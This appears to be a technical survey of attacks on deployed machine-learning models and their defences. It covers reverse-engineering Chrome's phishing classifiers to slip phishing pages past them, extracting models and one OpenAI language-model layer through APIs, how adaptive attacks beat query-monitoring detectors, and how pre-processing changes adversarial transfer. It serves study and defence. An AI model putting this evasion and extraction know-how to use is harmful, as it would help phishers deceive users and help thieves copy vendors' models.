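Outsiders have reverse-engineered models shipped in products including Apple's NeuralHash and the Cylance antivirus. The phishing filter in Google's Chrome is especially informative because researchers have studied it several times since 2016 as Google changed it. Phishing pages imitate a bank, shop or other trusted site to collect passwords. Chrome checks each address against a list of known phishing pages and uses a model shipped with the browser to classify pages not yet on the list.

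Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, examined the 2016 version, which had more than a billion users. It looked for features in a page's address, structure and wording, and combined them in 2,130 scoring rules. In slightly simplified notation, the calculation was

L = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ · (Vᵢ₁ × Vᵢ₂ × …), score = eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ).

Each rule i has a weight Wᵢ and up to four features, whose values V lie between 0 and 1. If any of these features is missing, the product is zero and the rule adds nothing to the total, L. Rules typical of phishing have positive weights, and rules typical of legitimate pages have negative ones. The second formula turns L into a score between 0 and 1, which reaches the threshold of 0.5 when L is zero.

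Google had hashed the features to protect them but had not hashed the weights. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length string of characters that is impractical to reverse. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result matches. The features of web pages are mostly words and parts of addresses, which are easy to guess from public collections of text. Within about a dozen hours, Liang and colleagues had identified 815 of the 1,009 features. That gave them 1,807 of the rules (84.8%) in full and another 196 in part, leaving 127 unknown.

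The researchers then used the recovered rules to alter 100 recent phishing pages, either by adding features of honest pages or by removing features of phishing pages. Each method got all 100 pages past the filter. When they removed features, no page needed more than five changes. In one example, four changes lowered the score from 0.9986 to 0.4591, and L from about 6.6 to −0.2, so a verdict that looked almost certain had depended on very few of the 2,130 rules.

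Chrome sent a page's address to Google only if the page scored 0.5 or more, and blocked the page if Google's servers confirmed the suspicion. The servers could correct the model's false alarms but not its misses, which are what a phisher wants, so a copy of the part on the device was nearly as useful to a phisher as an exact system copy. The list of known phishing pages might still catch a page that Google had learned about in some other way.

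Liang and colleagues considered how Google could protect the filter. Longer phrases would be harder to guess, but an attacker with a suitable collection of web pages could still guess them. Closed source code and obfuscation would slow an attacker down but not stop one, because the filter has to run on a machine that the attacker controls. They called protecting such filters an open problem.

### The image classifier

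Google later added a second model, which judges a page by its appearance. Miao and colleagues examined it in 2023. Chrome takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and passes it to a neural network, which returns 19 scores. One score is for harmless pages and the other 18 are for types of phishing, which seem to correspond to frequently imitated companies. Each phishing score has its own threshold.

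Google had protected this model in two of the ways described above, by hashing the names of its 19 outputs and compiling it with TensorFlow Lite. The hashing did little to hinder the attack, since the researchers only had to lower the phishing scores and could infer from examples what most of the outputs meant. To obtain gradients, they rebuilt the model in an uncompiled form. Both forms gave the right answer on all 20 pages checked.

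Miao and colleagues then collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier had detected. After they altered the pages' appearance, all 135 evaded it. Each alteration took an average of 10.7 minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, and more than 86% of that time was spent making the change survive when the screenshot was shrunk. Twenty of the pages also had to get past the older text-based model, and the 2016 approach still worked against it.

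The alterations were hard to notice. In a test, 23 computer science students who knew they were looking for changes correctly picked out 34.0% of the altered pages, but they reported changes almost as often in unaltered pages (33.1%).

The researchers served their pages from a local machine to avoid leaking them, and had to modify the browser's code to make it check local pages. The experiment therefore tested only the models on the device, not Google's lists or servers.

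Two simple defences worked well against the same pages. After the researchers retrained the classifier on 50 of the altered pages, it detected all of the remaining 85. Smoothing the screenshots to remove small irregularities exposed 92 of the 135, or 68.1%. But these tests only used attacks made before the defences. If Google shipped the retrained model, attackers would receive it too and could compute new gradients from it.

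### What Google changed and what it keeps

Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, followed Chrome's phishing filter through versions from 2019 to 2023. Google began to update the models separately from the browser and to send the text model's threshold from its servers. The threshold, which had been fixed at 0.5, changed to about 0.9, then to 0.2, and later back to 0.5. These updates let Google react quickly to new attacks, but they don't keep the threshold secret, because Chrome needs it on the device to make a decision.

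The study also tested how well the text model detected ordinary phishing pages. In May 2020, about a third of 300 such pages never reached the model, for reasons that included the model's failure to load. The study reports a detection rate of 14%, but attributes it to the 2020 model in one place and to the latest model in another. It did not measure false alarms, so it doesn't show whether Google had accepted many misses to avoid flagging legitimate sites. At that detection rate, a phisher who didn't try to evade the text model would get past it about six times in seven, and would have little use for a copy of it. A copy is useful for pages that the filter does detect, such as the 135 in the image experiment.

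Pourmohamad and colleagues tested what Google's servers did with the filter's reports by building harmless imitations of phishing sites and visiting them in Chrome. In May 2020, they left 175 sites unreported, so that Google could learn of them only through the browser. One of these sites reached the blocklist. Almost all of the sites they reported to Google directly reached it, at least in desktop Chrome. The researchers told Google about their findings in February 2021. Google accepted them and said it was working on improvements, but a smaller test that July found the same problems.

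By April 2023, the results were much better for simple login pages. Within a week, 34 of 70 such sites reached the blocklist under Standard Protection, Chrome's default setting, and 23 of 35 did under the stricter Enhanced Protection. Of 70 sites that used cloaking (showing automated checkers a harmless page), only four were on the list after a week. Google blocked none of another 70 built to a newer design. No site reached the list in the first half hour, and only 10% did in the first hour.

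Since then, Google has moved more of the decision off the device. According to Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, Standard Protection used to rely on a local copy of the blocklist that Chrome refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes, although the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes. Chrome on desktop and iOS now checks the list on Google's servers in real time. An attacker who could once have consulted the local copy offline now has to query Google.

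Enhanced Protection on desktop computers also uses Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the device. Google's *Chrome Security* describes its use against fake technical-support pages. When a page shows certain warning signs, Chrome gives its contents to Gemini Nano, which extracts information such as the page's apparent purpose. Chrome sends that information to Google's servers, which combine it with other information about the site and make the final decision.

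| Part of the protection | On the device | On Google's servers |
|---|---|---|
| List of known phishing pages | Under Standard Protection, formerly a copy up to an hour old | The current list |
| Models for text and appearance | The models and their thresholds | The check of pages that the models report |
| Language model | Gemini Nano and the signs that activate it | Other information about the site and the final decision |

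An attacker with a copy of Gemini Nano can study what it extracts from a page but can't tell offline what Google will decide. The weakness of 2016 partly remains, because the device still determines which pages the language model examines, and a page that shows none of the warning signs doesn't reach this final check. Google's *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* claims that Enhanced Protection keeps users "twice as safe" from phishing and other scams as Standard Protection. That is the company's own figure for the whole mode, and it doesn't separate the effect of the language model or measure resistance to an attacker who has studied the model.

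PhishLang, by contrast, is a browser extension that makes the entire decision on the device, using MobileBERT, and its source code is public. In its developers' tests, it detected 91.4% of new phishing pages, more than twice as many as the next-best tool. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh contrast this with a detection rate of 14% for Chrome, but they take that number from Pourmohamad and colleagues, so it predates Gemini Nano and comes from different pages. They also tested PhishLang against 16 kinds of evasion and fixed the weaknesses they found. Anyone who installs the extension has an exact system copy with white-box access, which a phisher could use to look for other kinds of evasion.

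## Protecting models kept on the vendor's servers

Google now makes more of Chrome's phishing decisions on its own servers. Many vendors go further and keep the entire model on their own servers. Customers send inputs over the internet and get back only answers, so an outsider has no model file to decrypt or chip to probe.

Unless someone steals the weights from the vendor, attackers have only black-box access to the model. This means they can't compute gradients on it, and the vendor can limit and watch their queries.

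But the service still has to answer queries, and every answer reveals something about the model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that the machine-learning services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence scores as well as labels. Customers could use the scores to judge how far to trust an answer, but the scores also made the models much easier to copy.

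### From answers to a copy

In model extraction, an attacker submits inputs, records the answers and uses the pairs as training examples for a surrogate model. The vendor's model does the labelling that the attacker would otherwise have to pay people to do. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the answers are right, because a good imitation also repeats the original's mistakes.

Some models are so simple that the attacker can calculate the weights directly. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no decisions, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the total into a probability:

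f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Anyone who sees the probability can reverse the last step, since w·x + β = ln(f(x) / (1 − f(x))). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose a lender's model takes only income and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For an applicant with neither, it returns 0.5, so β is 0. For an income of 1 and no debt, it returns 0.881, so the weight for income is about 2. For a debt of 1 and no income, it returns 0.047, so the weight for debt is about −3. These three queries reveal the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for the yes-or-no models they tested. The number of queries needed depends on how many inputs the model has, not on how much data the vendor used to train it.

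Neural networks don't allow such a simple solution, so the attacker has to train the surrogate. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to train a surrogate that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues judge an extracted model by three standards, in increasing order of difficulty. With f for the original and f̂ for the copy, these are:

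- **Accuracy:** how often f̂(x) is the correct answer.
- **Fidelity:** how often f̂(x) = f(x) on a chosen kind of input, errors included.
- **Functional equivalence:** f̂(x) = f(x) on every possible input.

Two equally accurate copies of a model can have quite different fidelity. Suppose the original and a copy each classify 95% of 1,000 photographs correctly, so each gets 50 wrong. If they make the same 50 mistakes, they agree on every photograph. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 100 photographs, or 10%. This difference doesn't matter to a rival who wants a free classifier, but an attacker who wants to fool the original needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

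Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a model that recognises small pictures of clothing. Even when trained on the original's own training images, the copies reached a fidelity of only 93.4% on ordinary test pictures. Fidelity fell to 67.1% on adversarial examples prepared against the original and 60.2% on random noise. Randomness in training caused some of the disagreement. When the researchers repeated the original's random choices, fidelity on adversarial examples rose to 73.6%, but tiny variations in the graphics processor's calculations still made the models differ. A trained surrogate can thus be a good guide to how the target treats normal inputs but a much worse one for altered inputs.

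Functional equivalence is the most that anyone can achieve from answers alone, because networks with different weights can give identical answers. In a network built from ReLU units (which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero), doubling one unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes none of the answers, so an attacker can't tell which version the vendor has. A functionally equivalent model has the same decision boundaries as the vendor's model and is just as useful for preparing adversarial examples, even if it isn't an exact model copy.

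Even this is infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues show that some of a network's behaviour can be confined to such a small part of the input space that finding it takes about p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input can have and k grows with the network's width. With 256 values per pixel and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries. Ordinary trained networks are not necessarily this hard to copy, but any efficient attack has to assume that its target isn't.

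### Four extractions from commercial products

Tramèr and colleagues copied small models hosted by BigML and Amazon. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) imitated three translation services in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how to imitate a Proofpoint email filter. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

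| Target | Queries | Cost | What the copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A BigML decision tree | 1,150 | Set by the model's owner | The whole model |
| Four Amazon models | 278 to 1,485 each | $0.03 to $0.15 each | The whole model and any pre-processing |
| Google, Bing and Systran translation, English to German | About 4.5 million sentences each | As little as $10, by the researchers' estimate | The behaviour of the whole service |
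| Proofpoint's email filter | Not given | Not given | The scores it gave to emails |
| OpenAI's ada and babbage | Under 20 million and under 40 million | $4 and $12 | One layer of each model |

Tramèr and colleagues attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. Their decision tree on BigML sorted people by credit risk through a series of questions, ending in one of 26 "leaves". Nearly every leaf had its own combination of label and confidence score, so the researchers could tell from an answer which leaf an input had reached. They changed one input value at a time and worked out all the questions in about ten minutes. They also recovered how Amazon's service grouped numbers before passing them to the model. The copies matched the originals on every input tested, although the models were very small and the researchers already knew a lot about their type.

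Without knowing how the translation services worked internally, Wallace and colleagues submitted ordinary English sentences and trained their own networks on the German translations. They compared the systems using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. On news articles, Bing scored 32.9 and its imitation 32.4, and the other two imitations were equally close to their originals. Because the researchers trained on finished translations, they copied the behaviour of each deployed system, including the effects of any processing before or after the model.

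Wallace and colleagues then used gradients from their imitations to prepare adversarial examples. In one test, they changed an English sentence so that a word in the German translation turned into its opposite. This worked on the imitations for 77.0% to 87.5% of sentences. Of those successes, 23.0% also worked on Systran, 22.0% on Google and 12.0% on Bing. Attacks prepared on a network that the researchers had trained without Google's answers transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks from the imitation. Copying the service therefore made attacks more likely to succeed, but most still failed, even though the imitations translated almost as well as the originals.

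Proofpoint's email filter exposed its scores to outsiders by writing them into message headers, the technical lines that accompany an email. According to the NVD entry, anyone who collected these scores could train a "copy-cat" model and use it to write malicious emails that would score better. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* links to a public code repository and to slides from the 2019 security conference DerbyCon. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives the vulnerability a low severity of 3.7 out of 10. The published description omits how many emails the copy needed and how well it matched the filter. The copy imitated only the scoring, so an attacker could still be wrong about what a recipient's mail system would do with a given score.

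Carlini and colleagues used a different principle. A language model's last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens (words and pieces of words) that could come next:

scores = W · g(p),

where p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of internal numbers and W is the layer's table of weights. Because h is much smaller than l, the scores can't vary freely. If h were 2 and l were 5, every list of five scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, and a third answer would add nothing new. By counting how many answers were truly independent, the researchers found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI confirmed.

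The same calculation gave Carlini and colleagues W, but only up to an unknown linear transformation. They had W·G for some h-by-h table G, and no number of queries would have revealed G. Apart from this transformation, the error was below 0.0007. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only h and estimated that recovering the layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. The recovered layer can't produce an answer without the model's other layers, so it doesn't meet any of Jagielski and colleagues' three standards. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it.

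### Extraction in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since made progress on recovering whole networks, but only small ones. The problem is hardest when the attacker sees only the final label. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) identifies an obstacle to the leading method. Some units in a network are almost always active, and to recover their weights directly, the attacker has to find inputs that switch them off. This becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

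The same three researchers later claimed the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), they recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, which classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, but these inputs were random numbers rather than pictures. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the model calculates with high precision.

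The larger of those networks has about 14,000 weights and constants, while one image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues imitated in 2019 had 193 million. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up a slow step in the leading method by several orders of magnitude, but the closest it gets to a realistic network is LeNet-5, a small image model from the 1990s. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct two networks that sort colour photographs into ten categories. Their reconstructions agreed with the originals on only 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs, even though the researchers had access to gradients and other internal values that a real attacker wouldn't have.

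Large language models pose further difficulties because they take words instead of freely adjustable numbers and contain components that these methods can't handle. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) says that nobody has extended Carlini and colleagues' attack past one layer, and attributes this to how little the outputs reveal about the layers below rather than to an undiscovered technique.

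The practical threat to a large hosted model is still imitation by training, which works on models of almost any size. People usually call it distillation when the target is a chatbot. The 193-million-weight classifier was trained on a billion Instagram photographs that outsiders couldn't obtain. Jagielski and colleagues used it to label about 1.3 million public photographs, then trained a new network on those labels. The new network's top five guesses included the correct category 94.26% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the original. But an identical network trained on the public labels reached 93.70%, so using the classifier's answers added only about half a percentage point. An attacker who already has good public data may therefore gain little accuracy from extraction, though fidelity, meaning agreement with the original model, improved somewhat more, from 95.11% to 96.24%.

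### Less informative answers

Vendors struggle to stop extraction because attackers use the same interface as customers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies the trade-off between a model's usefulness and its security as a critical problem for existing defences.

The simplest defence is to return a label without scores. Biswas and colleagues note that a label from K categories carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 10 bits for a model with 1,000 categories. An attacker can make up for this with more queries. For yes-or-no models, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 827 labels, instead of 41 answers with scores, to get a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. For some other models they needed up to 100 times as many queries. At Amazon's price in 2016, 827 predictions cost about eight cents, so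 the defence made extracting small models slower without making it expensive.

Hiding only some of the scores may achieve even less. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked the large image classifier using its top five scores instead of all 1,000, their copy's accuracy fell from 94.26% to 94.21%.

More specific restrictions can work better when the vendor knows which feature an attack uses. Carlini and colleagues used two options in OpenAI's interface. One let customers raise or lower the chance of particular tokens, and the other reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The attack was ten times cheaper with both options than with only one, so a vendor could forbid customers to combine them. Removing the first option would also have affected customers who used it to control the form of the model's answers. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned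 them.

A vendor can also change the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the scores. Enough noise would prevent their attack but could make the model less useful. For translation, Wallace and colleagues devised a subtler defence that generates 100 alternative translations of each sentence and picks a reasonably good one that would push an imitator's training in the wrong direction. In one setting, the imitation's BLEU score fell from 34.5 to 32.7, while the original's fell from 34.6 to 33.8. The share of adversarial examples that transferred to the original fell from 38% to between 32.5% and 27.0%, depending on the setting. The defence therefore requires much more computation and gives every customer slightly worse translations, and the attacker still gets a usable surrogate.

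### Query limits and identity checks

Query limits are most effective against attacks that need many queries. If a vendor allowed each customer 1,000 queries a day, collecting 4.5 million translations through one account would take more than 12 years, but the largest of the Amazon extractions would have finished on the second day.

Attackers can also learn to use fewer queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that reads house numbers in photographs, using a training method that learns from unlabelled pictures as well as labelled ones. With 250 answers from the original, the copy was 95.82% accurate, compared with 97.36% for the original. A copy trained in the ordinary way on 4,000 answers reached 94.25%. The researchers gave their attacker all of the original's training pictures without the labels, which is more than most real attackers would have. Still, the result shows that a query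 limit chosen with one method in mind may be far too high to stop another.

Limits also depend on knowing who is asking. If accounts are free, an attacker can open hundreds and use up the quota on each. A vendor can make new accounts harder to open by asking for a credit card or phone number, but an attacker may use other people's details, and some honest customers will go elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how often anyone could query the same prompt with altered token probabilities. To stop an attacker from dividing the work among accounts, the vendor would have to pool all its customers' queries, which creates a privacy problem.

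### Detecting suspicious sequences of queries

A vendor who records queries can look for patterns in them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) observed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that a query attack usually involves submitting the same picture repeatedly with tiny changes, which ordinary customers seldom do.

Their detector turns each picture into a short list of numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar lists to pictures that look alike. It saves these lists for each account. When a new picture arrives, the detector calculates the average distance between its list and the 50 closest lists from the same account. If this average is too small, the vendor can close the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

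They then ran two standard query attacks against a protected image classifier. Both always succeeded eventually, but the detector caught them many times first.

| Attack | Average queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |

Both attacks triggered one detection for about every 51 queries, because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and clears its records after each detection. If the vendor closed the account after each detection and a new one cost $1, a single adversarial example would cost $288 with the first attack and $6,377 with the second. When Chen and colleagues disguised the NES attack's queries to look less alike, the attack still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

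Later attacks did much better. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested four state-of-the-art detectors against attacks designed to adapt to them, and for each detector, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time. A vendor could set a stricter threshold, but this would produce more false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms. On a service with a million ordinary queries a day, even a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms daily, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate.

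Detectors that look for similar queries are also poorly suited to catching model extraction. Wallace and colleagues sent millions of different sentences taken from ordinary text, which had no reason to resemble one another more than a real customer's queries would. Researchers have proposed separate detectors for extraction, but Carlini and colleagues warn that such defences are often vulnerable to attack themselves.

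### Watermarks

A watermark is meant to help a vendor recognise a copy of its model. The vendor trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, such as labelling a certain pattern of dots as a giraffe. If a rival's model gives the dots the same label, the rival probably copied the vendor's model.

Watermarking works best for an exact model copy, which contains the odd answers to the secret inputs. A surrogate may not have them, because an attacker who doesn't know those inputs is unlikely to submit them during extraction. Further training can weaken a watermark, and in 2019 researchers published REFIT, a framework for removing watermarks. The vendor must also be able to query the suspected copy, which is possible when a company sells a stolen model but not when someone uses a surrogate at home to prepare attacks.

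### After the last query

Defences that limit or monitor queries have no effect on an attacker who works offline on an extracted model, as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face from the model's answers, but it took about 20,600 queries per person, or about 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to build a surrogate, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer. A vendor could have noticed the extraction but not the reconstruction, which was what violated people's privacy.

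Chen and colleagues say that their detector can't identify transfer attacks prepared without any queries, for example on a surrogate trained on public data. The attacker must still submit the finished input, but this may take very few attempts. At the transfer rates that Wallace and colleagues measured for reversed words, between 12% and 23%, an attacker would need about four to eight independent attempts on average. A detector that compares each query with 50 earlier ones would have too few of the attacker's queries to detect the attack.

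The vendor can still make the model harder to fool on the first attempt. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples prepared on other models. This offers some protection against transfer attacks, regardless of who sends them or how few queries they use. They keep the detector because the training does little against an attacker who can keep querying the model and adjusting the input.

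## Input processing: why an attack on the copied model fails on the system

An input that fools an exact copy of a model also fools the original, but only if both receive exactly the same numbers. In a deployed system they often don't. The attacker knows which numbers would fool f, but the vendor decides how t turns an upload into numbers, and t may discard part of the attacker's alteration or distort the rest.

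### Many inputs, one processed input

Most pre-processing turns many different inputs into the same processed input. If t(x) = t(x′), then f(t(x)) = f(t(x′)), however the model works. Engineers call such a system invariant to the difference between x and x′. The content filter, for example, crops each photograph to its central square, so the model's scores are invariant to changes in the left and right edges. If an attacker altered the whole photograph, the crop would remove a quarter of the changes.

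Resizing can discard far more of an attacker's changes. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, shrinks a picture by copying some of its pixels and ignoring the rest. To shrink a picture from 1,024 pixels a side to 224, it copies 50,176 of 1,048,576 pixels, or 4.8%. Changes an attacker makes to the other 998,400 pixels don't affect the model's answer.

Researchers often measure the size of an alteration by squaring the change in every colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know about the resizing spreads an alteration of size D evenly over the large picture. Only 4.8% of the squares reach the model, so the size of the alteration there is

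D × √(50,176 / 1,048,576) = D × 224 / 1,024 ≈ 0.22 D.

To get the same alteration to the model, the attacker has to make D about 1,024 / 224, or 4.6, times as large.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured this effect on ResNet-18, a publicly available image classifier. They ran HopSkipJump, a query attack that uses only the model's final label, with 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 pictures. Without pre-processing, the attack needed an average distortion of 3.6 to produce a wrong answer. They then put nearest-neighbour resizing in front of the model and compared an attack that ignored the resizing with one that accounted for it.

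| Side of the original picture | Pixels that reach the model | Predicted distortion, unaware (3.6 × side / 224) | Measured, unaware | Measured, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76.6% | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 512 | 19.1% | 8.2 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 1,024 | 4.8% | 16.5 | 16.5 | 3.7 |

The simple calculation predicts the results for unaware attackers almost exactly. It also suggests that ordinary photographs could require much more distortion. If the content filter used nearest-neighbour resizing, only 50,176 of the 12 million pixels in the demonstration photograph would reach its model, and an unaware attacker would need about 15 times the distortion.

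The paper's introduction gives a larger gap, from 3.7 to 28.5, but the 28.5 comes from running the attack with its default settings. Tuning them reduced it to 16.5. The total distortion is also a poor guide to how bad the picture looks. At 16.5, the average change to each colour value in the large picture is about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for a distortion of 3.6 in a picture of 224 pixels a side. The unaware attacker changes about 21 times as many pixels as necessary, but doesn't change each pixel by more.

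The aware attack avoids this waste by working at the size the model uses. Once it has found an alteration that fools the model, it calculates the smallest change to the full-size picture that shrinks to the same result. Someone with an exact copy of the model could find the alteration offline, using gradients instead of queries. The last column therefore gives an idea of how useful a model copy is to an attacker who also knows the resizing method, and it shows that resizing hardly hinders such an attacker.

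An attacker who doesn't know about the input processing can't make up for it with more queries. Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA, another label-only attack, with between 500 and 50,000 queries per picture. The distortion stopped falling after about 10,000 queries, and it stayed higher for the unaware version of the attack than for the aware one.

### Averaging, rounding and compression

Most systems use smoother resizing methods, such as bilinear interpolation, which makes each pixel of the small picture a weighted average of four neighbouring pixels in the large one. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels a side to 224 this way still leaves about 81% of the large picture's pixels unused, because there are gaps between the groups of four.

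Averaging forces even an informed attacker to use more distortion. Raising a single pixel by 0.01 takes a distortion of 0.01. Raising an equal average of four pixels by 0.01 means raising all four, which takes √4 × 0.01, or 0.02. The weights in bilinear interpolation are usually unequal, so the distortion normally less than doubles. Sitawarin and colleagues measured a distortion of 6.0 for the aware attack, 1.7 times the figure without pre-processing. The unaware attack needed 25.5 because it was also subject to averaging and made changes to pixels that had no effect.

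Rounding also disrupts the attacker's changes. A standard image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so saving an altered picture changes it slightly. This alone raised the unaware result from 3.6 to 5.0. Coarser rounding does more damage. If a system rounds to 16 levels, these lie 17 steps apart on the file's scale of 0 to 255, while a distortion of 3.6 changes the average value by about 2.4 steps. Assuming that values are spread evenly between the levels, about 86% of the altered values would round to the same level as before the alteration. The other 14% would jump by a full 17 steps, so the model would receive a patchy, exaggerated version of the attacker's pattern.

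| Pre-processing | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Bicubic resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

For rounding and JPEG compression, the aware attack needed less distortion than an attack on the bare model. This may be because an attacker who knows where the rounding boundaries lie can choose values that need only a small change to cross one. JPEG also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of patterns in the picture instead of individual pixels. Compression by a neural network was much harder to overcome, and even the aware attack needed a distortion of 15.8. The paper's claim that such attacks regain their full strength therefore doesn't hold for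 every kind of pre-processing.

The JPEG result also depended heavily on tuning. With its default settings, the aware attack needed a distortion of 22.2, more than the tuned unaware attack needed. Sitawarin and colleagues tried several settings for each attack and reported the best result, without counting the queries a real attacker would need to find those settings. An attacker with a copy of the model could do this tuning offline, without querying the system.

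The researchers conclude that getting the pre-processing right matters more than choosing a stronger attack. This holds for heavy resizing but not for light cropping. With heavy resizing, the weakest attack that took the resizing into account needed a distortion of 5.8, while the strongest attack that didn't needed 16.5. With light cropping, HopSkipJump needed less distortion without knowledge of the cropping (4.2) than Sign-OPT, a weaker attack, needed with it (5.8).

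### One face model behind seven detectors

In these experiments the attacker queried the system and had no copy of the model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the case of a copied model. The attacker and the target system used the same face-recognition model, ArcFace, with the same weights, and differed only in their pre-processing.

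A face-recognition system first runs a separate face detector, which finds the face and draws a box around it. The system crops the picture to the box, resizes it and passes it to the recognition model, which turns the face into a list of numbers. The system then compares this list with the one from a known photograph to get a similarity score between −1 and 1, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The attacker that Croft and colleagues consider wants to prevent a match. This could be someone who alters their own photographs before posting them, so that strangers can't use face recognition to identify them.

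The researchers used 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, three published attacks and seven face detectors. For each attack, they prepared altered photographs with each detector, then tested them on systems that used each of the seven. The table gives some of the success rates for an attack called LowKey.

| Detector used to prepare the attack | System with MTCNN | System with OpenCV | System with Dlib | System with CenterFace |
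|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| OpenCV | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Dlib | 0.53 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| MediaPipe | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| CenterFace | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

LowKey succeeded every time the attacker and the system used the same face detector. When the attacker had prepared the photographs with MediaPipe or CenterFace and the system used OpenCV, LowKey's success rate fell to 0.22, even though the attacker had every weight of the recognition model. The success rates of the other two attacks fell less, to between 0.31 and 0.54.

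The detectors draw different boxes, so the same alteration appears at a different position and scale in the cropped picture. Croft and colleagues also found that the model relied on different parts of the face depending on the crop. As they expected, detectors with similar boxes were somewhat more interchangeable, but the overlap between boxes explained only about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

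Attacks prepared with OpenCV succeeded 92% of the time against the CenterFace system, while attacks prepared with CenterFace succeeded only 22% of the time against the OpenCV system. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set separately for each system so that it would wrongly match 5% of pairs of different people. Attacks prepared with CenterFace left an average similarity of about 0.7 on both the OpenCV and Dlib systems but succeeded 22% of the time against OpenCV and 80% against Dlib, so the same weakened alteration can be enough for one system and fail on another.

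An attacker who has the right detector can still get the wrong crop, because an alteration meant for the recognition model also disturbs the detector and shifts the box. In the main experiment, the researchers avoided this by keeping the box from the unaltered photograph. When they let the detector draw the box again, the new box overlapped the old one by about 93%. This small shift raised the average similarity for LowKey from −0.58 to −0.30, a considerable loss for the attacker. A live system has to find the face in the altered picture, so the success rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

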